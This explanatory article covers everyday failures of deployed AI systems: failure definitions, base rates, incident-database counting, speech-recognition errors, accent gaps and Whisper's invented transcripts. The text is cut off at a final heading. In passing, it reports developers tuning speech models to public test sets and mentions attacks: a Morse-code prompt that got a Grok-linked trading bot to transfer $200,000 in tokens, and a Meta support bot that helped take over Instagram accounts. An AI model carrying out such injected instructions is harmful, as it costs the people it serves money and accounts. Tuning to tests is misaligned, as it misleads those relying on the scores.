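# Everyday failures of deployed AI systems: malfunction, hacking, mishearing and misidentification

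## What counts as a failure and how failures are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems transcribe what patients tell their doctors, compare faces with police photographs, answer customers' questions, carry out office tasks and drive cars. All of them sometimes fail. For example, a transcript contains a sentence nobody spoke, a camera system identifies the wrong person, or a chatbot cites a court case that does not exist. Engineers measure such failures in tests and in the logs of running systems, while editors and researchers collect them from the news. The resulting numbers can differ by orders of magnitude, and interpreting them requires a few definitions and some basic arithmetic.

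### The model and the deployed system

What people call "the AI" is usually a model, a program fitted to large amounts of data that turns an input into an output such as a score, a label or text. Almost everyone encounters it as part of a deployed system, which also includes the software, data, settings and people that turn the model's output into an action in real use.

A hospital alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, uses a patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, which software copies from the medical record. A model turns these into a score, say 0.74. If the hospital has set the alert threshold at 0.7, a warning appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse calls a doctor, who orders antibiotics and fluids, and the patient receives them. Any of these steps can go wrong. The record may hold another patient's blood test, the model may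 misjudge an unusual patient, or the nurse may have stopped reading the warnings. Engineers list such failures in failure analysis tables.

The last step, from score to action, matters as much as the score. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly digest of press reports, lists a case from February 2026 in which staff nearly gave a dialysis patient intravenous fluids because of a sepsis alert, reportedly AI-generated, but a clinician stepped in. An alert can be right about the infection and still lead to harm in such a patient, because failed kidneys cannot clear the extra fluid. Test results for a model therefore do not carry over to every system that contains it. For example, two hospitals that run the same model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 will see different failures.

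A failure is an outcome outside what the system was meant to do under its stated operating conditions, meaning the users, inputs, tools and environment it was tested and approved for. Whether an output is a failure can depend on these conditions. In January 2026 a navigation system in Spokane, Washington, reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, and seven people were hurt. The same route would have been safe for a car. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, likewise ties reliability to "a particular scope". Its example is a team that sets a target accuracy and failure limits before launch, then keeps checking the running system against them. If nobody wrote down such limits, people have to argue afterwards about whether a bad outcome was a failure.

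The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which it defines by harm rather than by failure. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Under these definitions, a wrong transcript that a doctor corrects is a failure but not an incident. A convincing fake video used to swindle someone is an incident, even though the software did what its user wanted.

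### Three causes

Sometimes the model makes a mistake on ordinary input. In March 2026 a delivery robot in Chicago reportedly drove into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Errors like these recur at a fairly steady rate as long as the inputs stay the same, so engineers can estimate the rate from a sample and lower it with better training data or a different threshold.

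In other cases the surrounding software is at fault, and the model may have made no mistake. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools), reportedly had a database that exposed users' private messages and the access tokens that let programs log in to other services. Such a fault tends to affect all users at once or none, so last month's average failure rate is a poor guide to next month's.

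Deliberate attacks also cause failures. In May 2026 a user of the social network X reportedly sent a Morse code prompt that got a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Attackers choose inputs to cause failures and can try again after each miss. A system that has never failed in ordinary use may therefore fail on the first deliberate attempt, and a failure rate for attacks means little without a description of the attacker and the number of tries.

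Some cases fit more than one category. In May 2026, a Meta support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of well-known Instagram accounts, which required both an intruder and a bot with enough power over accounts to help one. Atherton classifies such cases by their "main posture", either ordinary workflow failure or adversarial use. This convention is sensible but leaves a good deal to the editor's judgement.

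### Thresholds, false alerts and base rates

A system that raises alerts or reports matches can produce a false positive, which is an alert or match where there should be none, or a false negative, which is a missed alert or match. If a hospital lowers the threshold of its sepsis alarm from 0.7 to 0.5, the alarm will catch more patients with sepsis but also go off for more patients without it. If the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and the right choice depends on how much harm each does. Some fields have their own error measures, such as word error rate in speech recognition and false positive identification rate in face recognition.

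How much to trust an alert also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases where the thing being looked for is present. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a detector and the police want 10 of them. If the detector catches 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, it will produce about 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
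| Wanted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not wanted | about 10 | about 99,980 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 19 | about 99,981 | 100,000 |

Of some 19 alerts, 9 are right and about 10 are wrong. More than half the people the detector picks out are the wrong people, simply because innocent passers-by outnumber wanted ones by ten thousand to one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases caught and *f* the share of other cases wrongly flagged, the share of alerts that are right is

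*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

which here comes to 47%. Put the same detector where 1,000 of the 100,000 people are wanted and it gives 900 true alerts against the same 10 or so false ones, and 99% of its alerts are right. Nothing about the detector has changed.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector makes about 11 mistakes in 100,000 cases, an accuracy of 99.989%. If it were switched off, it would make 10 mistakes, all of them missed suspects, and its accuracy would rise to 99.99%. When a vendor quotes a single accuracy figure for a rare target, a buyer should ask for both error rates and for the base rate where the system will be used.

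### Why a count is not a rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of use over which they are counted, such as miles, calls, searches or tasks. Without a measure of exposure, a rise in failures may mean only that more people are using the system. This point is familiar in public health, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people notice and report harm, how widely the system is used, and how often using it causes harm.

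Counting failures from press reports can be badly misleading. Suppose a telephone assistant mishandles 100 of 1 million calls in its first year and 200 of 4 million in its second. Its failure rate has halved, even though the number of failures has doubled. If newspapers report a tenth of the failures in the first year and a fifth in the second, because the subject has become fashionable, the press count rises from 10 to 40. Anyone relying on that count would think the service had become four times worse.

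Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" and then estimating the trends in harm and exposure separately. If both exposure and harm per use are growing, the problem is "escalating"; if exposure grows while harm per use falls, it is "mitigating". Under their method, the analyst abstains when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of a hundred. As a test case, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports, for chatbot conversations that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries each summarised a large number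 of cases.

The approach shows whether risk is rising or falling, but not its absolute level. It also assumes that reporting bias stays roughly stable from one period to the next, which is doubtful while press interest in AI is growing.

A count of zero failures should also be reported with the number of trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of getting through *n* tries without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *n* is large. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. To support the detector's claimed false-alert rate of 0.01% with a clean record, a tester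 would need about 30,000 innocent people to walk past it without an alert.

Even that assumes the trials resemble real use and nobody updates the system in the meantime. The rule offers little assurance against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

### What the incident databases hold

Most of the figures that politicians and journalists quote come from two public collections. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world. Its founders modeled it on aviation accident records. Anyone can submit a press report, and human editors decide whether it qualifies and merge reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards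 and unrelated news.

Both have grown quickly. Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. By Atherton's numbering, the database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. In mid-November 2026 the newest entry on its home page was number 1828, 210 after the last entry in the May to July batch. The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Its running total, which includes hazards, was about 18,935 when the OECD page carried entries for 10 November and about 19,533 on 1 December, an increase of roughly 28 a day.

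These curves don't measure how often AI fails, partly because much of the material concerns deliberate misuse. Of the 148 entries that Atherton sorted for May to July 2026, 64 fall under scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual imagery, where the tool mostly worked as its user intended. Another 19 concern errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, and 18 concern robots, vehicles and other systems acting in the physical world.

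The entries also depend on what the editors notice. Twelve consecutive entries in that batch, numbers 1513 to 1524, come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. The AI Incident Database credits him with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93. Events can also be entered long after they happen. The 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake was added in 2026.

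Automated collection picks up more entries, including some odder ones. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed among its hazards a forecast that advanced AI could wipe out global asset values, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. Another entry, classed as an incident, combined real attacks on Canadian government networks with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The sorting software also uses a four-day window, so a later article about an old event is likely to count as a new event. According to a note on the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they attract more coverage. That is roughly what one would expect if much of the rise in coverage came from the growth of AI reporting in general.

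Collecting incidents from the press misses far more of them than it counts twice. Journalists cover only some of what happens, and volunteers submit only some of that coverage, as Atherton told Booth (2026) for the *TIME* article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Booth adds that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, often because reports of a scam name the platform that carried it but not the tool used to make it. Sudden, dramatic events reported in English are more likely to be recorded than slow or scattered harm, and a garbled transcript that wastes ten minutes of a clerk's time will hardly ever make the news. Company records give much higher counts. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving agents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known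 to have caused real-world harm. By comparison, Atherton's batch for May to July has 11 entries under agents and cybersecurity.

Surveys offer a partial check. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, and that did not cover China, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 55%. Among the organisations that reported incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey does not measure how much AI was used either, so neither result shows whether AI became more or less reliable per use.

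Driverless cars are the main exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also records the miles they drive, so a collision rate can be calculated. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those official records with the AI Incident Database. From July 2014 to February 2025, the database held 75 driverless-car incidents, with a mean reporting delay of 170 days and no incidents in 57% of the months. The researchers corrected these press-based counts for delay and mileage and modeled them statistically, but judged the models inadequate for determining risk without a panel of experts to interpret them.

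Few other uses of AI have anything like California's records. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving systems it classes as high-risk and the most powerful general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities don't have to pool or publish them. The laws in California and New York on advanced AI models cover only a few developers and the most serious events. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

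## How speech systems mishear

Transcription errors seldom appear in the incident databases, but they are easy to measure. A tester plays a recording to the system, compares the transcript with what the speaker said and counts the wrong words. Published error rates range from about one word in a hundred on clean audiobook recordings to about one in three on conversations in a regional dialect.

Most voice products process speech in steps. In a smart speaker, a small detector waits for a wake word such as "Hey Google". Software turns the speech that follows into features, numbers that describe how loud each range of pitch is at each moment. An encoder converts the features into a representation of speech sounds, and a decoder converts that into words. The device then carries out the command. Dictation software skips the wake word and prints the words as a transcript. Each step can lose information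 that later steps cannot recover.

### Waking by mistake

A voice assistant has to process sound all day to detect its wake word. A small program on the device holds the last second or two of sound in memory, scores how closely it resembles the wake word, and starts a recording when the score passes a threshold. If a television or a stray phrase triggers the program, the device records people who were not talking to it. Engineers call this false positive a false accept. In a false negative, the program misses the wake word and the user has to repeat it.

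Raising the detector's threshold reduces false accepts but increases missed calls, the same tradeoff as with the sepsis alarm. Engineers count missed calls per hundred attempts but false accepts per hour of listening, because the detector can go off at any moment. If it produced ten scores a second, or 864,000 a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false accept on each, it would still wake the device by mistake nearly once a day on average. The base rate is tiny, as it was for the police detector, because almost no household sound is the wake word.

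Designers therefore often add a second check. The small detector gets a low threshold, so it misses few calls, and a larger model examines each candidate before the assistant responds. Suppose the first stage catches 99% of real calls and lets through 20 false ones a day. If the second stage keeps 98% of the real calls and rejects 95% of the false ones, the household gets one false wake-up a day, and the assistant answers about 97% of calls. The second model can run on the device or on the company's servers. On a server it can be larger and more accurate, but the device then has to send audio out of the house for every candidate, including the false ones.

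Recordings of this kind led to two large settlements in the United States. In a 2019 lawsuit, users accused Apple of obtaining private conversations when its assistant, Siri, woke unintentionally, and of sharing them with third parties. A federal judge approved a $95 million settlement on 4 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod*, 2025). The amended approval order of 22 September covers owners of Siri devices whose confidential communications Apple obtained or shared through an unintended activation between 17 September 2014 and 31 December 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Lopez v. Apple, Inc*, 2025). An appeal delayed payment, and Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* gives 23 January 2026 as the approximate payment date.

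In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit by users who objected to receiving advertisements after false accepts by Google Assistant, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The court gave preliminary approval in March and final approval in the autumn. Rijo's *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the lawyers will receive $22.7 million and that 1.49 million claimants will receive between $2 and $56 each. Dividing the remainder among the claimants gives an average of about $30, before any other costs.

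Google denied wrongdoing, and Apple did not acknowledge any, as Courthouse News noted. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on how often the devices had activated by mistake. The number of claimants does not measure this, since it reflects who owned a device and filled in a form.

### From sound to words

Once the device is recording, software cuts the sound into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy in each frequency band. Whisper, a widely used speech model from OpenAI, uses 80 bands in its smaller versions and 128 in its large-v3 version. Background noise adds energy to the same bands as the voice. Echo carries sound from each slice into the next. Crosstalk, when two people speak at once, puts both people's speech into the same slice, with nothing to mark which sounds belong to whom.

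Current models cope with some of this surprisingly well. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues ran nine openly available models on about 43,000 recordings, first clean and then with noise, echo or gaps added. In Fair-Speech, one of their two main collections, Americans of different backgrounds read the same sentences. The table gives the word error rates of Whisper and a newer model from Alibaba on Fair-Speech. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken.

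| Recording | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Strong echo | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Noise as loud as the voice | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| 30% of the sound blanked out | 36.8% | 33.9% |

Echo had almost no effect on the transcript, and most words were still transcribed correctly even with very loud noise. Blanking out part of the sound, as a bad phone connection does, ruined about a third of the transcript. The tests did not include a second speaker, so they don't show the effect of crosstalk.

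The encoder typically fails on pronunciation. It has learned from recordings which sounds go with which words, so when a speaker's sounds differ from those recordings, the system may write "cot" for "caught", "pin" for "pen" or "tess" for "test". Voices differ by age as well as by region. *Back to Basics* (2026), which compares seven systems, notes that developers train and test mostly on recordings of working-age adults. Children have higher voices, less regular rhythm and more false starts. Old age can make a voice quieter, breathier, hoarser and slower.

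How much the encoder compresses the sound may also matter. Among three models of roughly similar size, Ginjala and colleagues found the smallest differences between accents in the model that compressed the sound least, and the largest in the one that compressed it most. They suggest that compression discards the fine detail that separates one accent's vowels from another's. The evidence for this is thin, because they compared only three models, which also differed in training data and design, and the order changed when they compared ethnic groups instead of accents.

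The decoder chooses the words. Many word sequences can fit the same sound, so most decoders weigh how well each sequence fits the sound against how probable it is as language. Some older systems have no language component and spell out the encoder's output. Whisper's decoder learned which word sequences are probable in English from 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. The newest systems add a full language model already trained on huge amounts of text.

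Favoring common phrases helps when part of the sound is unclear and the speaker is saying something ordinary. It hurts when the speaker says something unusual, because a common phrase that fits the sound fairly well can outrank a rare one that fits it better. In one test recording, Whisper turned "Kimberley Macdonald" into "kim ming mcdonnell". Together AI, a company that hosts AI models, also found that speech models fail disproportionately on names and other short items that carry much of a message's information. The rest of a sentence doesn't predict a surname or a street name, so the decoder has only the sound to go on. A decoder can also produce fluent text with no basis in the recording.

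A misheard word matters more when a system acts on it than when a person reads it. A voice assistant that mishears "call Joan" as "call John" will call the wrong person, but someone reading the minutes of a meeting can often guess what a garbled phrase should have been.

### Counting wrong words

To calculate a word error rate, software lines up the transcript with a reference, usually a text that a trained person wrote from the same recording, and finds the smallest number of changes that turn one into the other. With *S* substituted words, *D* deleted words, *I* inserted words and *N* words in the reference, the rate is

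(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose a doctor says "Do not take fifteen milligrams tonight" and the system writes "do take fifty milligrams tonight". It has deleted "not" and substituted "fifty" for "fifteen", which makes 2 errors in 6 words, or 33%. A patient who followed this transcript would take more than three times the dose the doctor had forbidden. Another system writes "do not take the fifteen milligram tonight". With one insertion and one substitution, it also scores 33%, although any reader would understand it correctly.

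Word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. If someone says "yes" and the system writes "yes it is", the rate is 200%. Testers also standardize the system's transcript and the correct one before comparing them, so that writing "15" instead of "fifteen" does not count as an error. They usually remove capitals, punctuation and fillers such as "um". This is reasonable for comparing products, but it makes "No, more insulin" and "No more insulin" identical, so a system that confuses them still has an error rate of 0%.

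Word error rate is still useful because it is easy to compute and widely used. A hospital or bank should also count errors in the words that matter to it, such as drug names, doses, account numbers and negations.

### The leaderboard and its average

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known public comparison of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which is run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As of 27 March 2026, the comparison covered 86 systems and 12 collections of recordings, with separate rankings for short English clips, long English recordings and five other European languages. Developers submit a script that runs their model, and the maintainers rerun it before publishing a score. The same software standardizes every transcript. The main ranking uses the plain average of a system's word error rates on the English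 collections, so five hours of speeches in the European Parliament count as much as a hundred hours of financial meetings.

At that date Transcribe, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, had the lowest average error rate, 5.42%. The tenth-placed system had 6.05% and Whisper large-v3 had 7.44%. At 150 words a minute, 5.42% comes to almost 490 errors in an hour of speech. Cohere's published scores for Transcribe range from 1.25% on clean audiobooks to 8.13% on meetings and 10.86% on companies' earnings calls. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, Transcribe's average rose to 9.73%, while the leading model, from the company ElevenLabs, averaged 7.32%.

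By late July 2026, newer models had posted lower averages, including IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 at 5.33% and ARK-ASR-3B at 5.04%. ARK's average is not directly comparable with the others because it leaves out a collection of TED talks, one of the easier tests. Without those talks, Transcribe would average 5.84% and Granite 5.65%, so ARK's lead is larger than it looks.

A bigger difficulty is that the test recordings are public, so developers can tune their models to them. The makers of MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B, a recent entry, say they trained it on the training portions of the leaderboard's collections. Lebryk, Bezzam and colleagues examined 11 open models in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* and concluded that high scores on popular public tests can partly reflect tuning to those tests rather than general transcription ability.

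Hugging Face responded in May 2026 by adding secret recordings to its speech recognition leaderboard. They cover American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents, in both read and conversational speech. The default average still excludes them, though visitors can switch them on, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). The two companies that supplied the recordings also sell training data to developers, so a customer's model might have an advantage. In July, including the recordings moved a Zoom system from fourth place to first. Because the leading systems' scores are so close, the ranking is good for drawing up a shortlist, which a buyer should then test on recordings of its own users.

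### Accents and dialects

Researchers have documented for years that speech systems mishear some groups of speakers more often than others. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the differences may have faded.

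In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested this expectation on 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 by organisations including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They used eight datasets from four collections of accented English that none of the developers had used for testing. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or standard southern British, with the accent the systems recognised worst on average. The average gap across the 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points between Irish and southern British English to 26 points between Vietnamese-accented and American English.

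The researchers then checked whether newer systems had smaller gaps, and found a statistically significant narrowing in only two of the eight datasets. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with each of the last few releases, and the newest system was back at the historical average of about 9 points.

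Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, where a later system does worse than an earlier one. The average setback was larger for the minority accent in every dataset, and significantly larger in six. In one set of short sentences, it was 14.4 points for speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, and 2.6 points for mainstream Americans. The researchers blame the developers' choice of tests. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered varied accents at all. Developers may therefore never find out that a new system is worse at recognizing Ugandan English, though they would notice the same problem with American English before release.

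Some of these numbers are worse than most speakers would experience. The gap is large by design, because it is measured using the worst-recognised of as many as 23 accents. The largest setback, 65 points, comes from comparing a version of Whisper with MMS, a Meta model built to cover more than a thousand languages, and no Whisper user would have received MMS as an update.

Larger or newer versions of the same speech system are not always more accurate. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper's large-v3 was better overall than the smaller medium version, but had a higher word error rate on Indian-accented English (19.0% against 13.2%), mainly because it inserted far more words that nobody had said. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang and co-workers tested nine company systems and three of their own on Dutch speech. They also report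 that companies' updates do not always improve results or narrow the gaps between groups.

To separate the effect of pronunciation on recognition errors from that of vocabulary, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings of long-term Pacific Northwest residents reading words from the same list, each in the phrase "write … today". In 2022, they ran the recordings through four commercial systems.

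| System | African American | White | Chicanx | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Averaged across the systems, the error rate was 15% for white speakers and between 20% and 23% for the other groups. Since everyone read the same kind of material, grammar and word choice cannot explain much of the difference. The researchers trace many errors to particular vowels, such as those in "cot" and "caught", which some speakers pronounce differently and others pronounce the same. The choice of product mattered even more than the speaker's group. Amazon's worst result, 13%, was better than every other company's best. But the study had only four speakers per group, so one unusual voice could shift a figure considerably. All four companies have also updated their systems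 since 2022.

Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, tried four systems on interviews with people from Newcastle, in north-east England, and kept the best, Rev AI, which still had a word error rate of 31.95%. They then classified more than 3,000 dialect-related errors. Here too, most came from local pronunciation, and the rest came from local words and grammar. Men, and the youngest and oldest speakers, had higher error rates. Dialect accounts for only part of the overall error rate, because these were spontaneous conversations, which are harder to transcribe than read sentences in any accent.

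Newer models make fewer mistakes for everyone, but the differences between groups remain. Black speakers had the highest word error rate on Fair-Speech in all nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested. With the most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, their rate was 8.5%, against 2.8% for white speakers. With the oldest, Wav2Vec2, it was 41.6%, about 1.6 times the rate of the best-recognised group. The newer model is less fair by ratio, with a threefold difference, but its gap is under 6 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the older model. Black users are far better off with the newer model because it makes far fewer errors on their speech. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing each group's error rate together with the relative gap.

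### People mishear too

Besides comparing groups of speakers, researchers can compare a system with people who hear the same recordings. Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, using speech from Dutch children, older adults and speakers of Flemish. In this comparison, which they call preliminary, the systems did about as well as native Dutch listeners, and in some cases better. The best system was Google Telephony, a model for phone calls.

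For the bachelor's thesis *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) had 20 adults, half of them parents or caretakers, transcribe 40 sentences spoken by children aged 7 to 11. The adults had a word error rate of 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google Telephony and 18.5% for a research model. Parents and caretakers did no better than the other adults. None of the differences was statistically significant, but 40 sentences are too few to show that people and machines are equally good. Google's lead over the adults was 4.8 percentage points when all the words were pooled, but 3.2 when each sentence counted equally.

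The listeners were at a disadvantage because they heard each clip only once. In a trial run, one participant's error rate fell from 20.4% to 13.7% after they heard the clips up to three times. Huisman had also discarded clips with intrusive background noise, which probably helped both the listeners and the speech systems. Huisman, Popa and colleagues found that the choice of test recordings affected their conclusions.

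Even so, some speech is hard for anyone to follow, and the Dutch results suggest that this may explain part of the gap between accents. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* also supports this explanation. It compared Whisper with 75 people on 300 English sentences, half of them by speakers with a Spanish accent. The accents affected both to a similar degree, although people and the model used the context of the sentence differently. These findings don't contradict Metzger and colleagues, because a system can understand speech as well as a stranger would and still serve some customers much worse than others.

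People and machines also make different kinds of mistakes. Huisman's listeners left out many more words than the systems did, probably because people tend to write nothing when they cannot make out a phrase. Most speech systems write their best guess instead. Readers can see a gap in a transcript, but a wrong guess looks like the rest of the text. In conversation, people can also ask the speaker to repeat what they said.

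### What reduces the errors

The most direct remedy is to train the system on the kind of speech it will encounter. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) found that further training on recordings of Dutch children and a custom text prompt each lowered Whisper's word error rate on two datasets. One of the datasets had also supplied training material, so the gain there may be overstated. Together AI trained Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings, made with voice-cloning software that spoke English names with the pronunciation of other languages. This raised the model's accuracy on names by 60% in relative terms, which would take a system from 40% of names right to 64%, for example. People whose first language is not English gained most. This is the company's own research on a small model, and a stronger model would have less room to improve.

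In an earlier study cited by Serditova and Tang, extra training improved overall accuracy but did not change the gap between men and women. Developers therefore need varied test recordings as well as varied training recordings. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) provides one such test set and warns that strong scores on native English do not guarantee reliable results on Nepali-accented English. More than half of its 57 participants work in engineering or technology, so the set may not represent how other Nepalis speak. An organisation that buys speech recognition can also keep a few hours of checked recordings from its own users, calculate the error rate for each group, and repeat the test after every update.

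Many systems accept a custom vocabulary for names and technical terms. The user supplies a list, such as the doctors and drugs at a clinic, and the decoder gives those words a higher probability. This takes little effort and requires no training. But if the boost is too strong, listed words start to replace similar unlisted ones. A clinic that lists Xanax, a sedative, but not Zantac, a heartburn drug, may find Xanax in its notes where a doctor said Zantac.

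Some errors will get through all of this, and the easiest way to catch the dangerous ones is to read critical items back to the speaker. An assistant might say "Fifteen milligrams, one five. Is that right?" before it records a dose. If it mishears 2 doses in 100 and speakers catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, 2 doses in 1,000 will still be wrong. Saying the digits separately matters because people confuse "fifteen" and "fifty" as easily as machines do. Reading back every sentence would be tedious, and people who have to confirm too often soon say yes without listening, so designers should reserve it for doses, names, payments and anything else that is hard to undo.

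## When transcription invents words nobody said

Besides mishearing what a doctor says, speech systems also write sentences when nobody has spoken. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, played everyday sounds to Whisper and got "i'm the best" for a rooster, "the train is coming up" for a car horn and "thank you" for a jackhammer. Engineers call this a hallucination, which means content that isn't supported by the system's input or sources. Chatbots' false answers are a closely related problem.

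### Why a decoder writes over silence

Whisper's decoder writes a transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the recording and on the text so far. If *a* is the recording and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens, the probability of the whole transcript is

P(*w*₁ | *a*) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁, *a*) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁, *a*).

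When someone speaks clearly, the recording determines most of these choices. When it contains only the hum of a refrigerator, the probabilities depend almost entirely on which words tend to follow one another, which is enough to produce fluent text. As Zolkepli (2026) points out in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, the decoder also has no token for silence. It can return an empty transcript only by stopping before it writes anything.

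Whisper's training data, which OpenAI gathered from the internet and did not check by hand, made this harder. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain that silence, noise and music in such recordings may be paired with unrelated text. For instance, a video might end with music while the subtitles read "thank you for watching". Whisper often invents that phrase, its Malay equivalent and the Russian for "to be continued".

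Whisper has a safeguard against transcribing silence. It estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech and averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. By default, it discards the text if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. Suppose the decoder gives "thank" a probability of 20%, and "you", "for", "watching" and the end marker 90% each. The average is −0.41, so Whisper keeps the sentence, however high the no-speech probability is. Stock phrases pass easily because each word makes the next one predictable.

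Sometimes the decoder gets stuck and repeats itself. Zolkepli tested the faster "turbo" version of Whisper on clips that each contained a word or phrase repeated a known number of times. On one clip in twenty, the transcript had at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip.

Invented text affects some speakers more than others. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those were harmful, for example by describing violence. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused longer, and long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia.

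### Why word error rate misses it

Word error rate is the number of transcription errors divided by the number of words spoken. It is undefined for silent clips, so the usual test collections leave them out. A system could invent a sentence for every pause in recordings from a hospital ward and still rank first on a leaderboard built from audiobooks and speeches.

Invented words count as insertions in the word error rate, but they barely change it in a long recording. An hour of speech has about 9,000 words, so a ten-word sentence that nobody said raises the rate by about 0.1 percentage points, as much as ten misspelled names would. Researchers therefore test systems on clips without speech and report the share of clips for which the system produces text.

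### Why the test audio moves the figure so much

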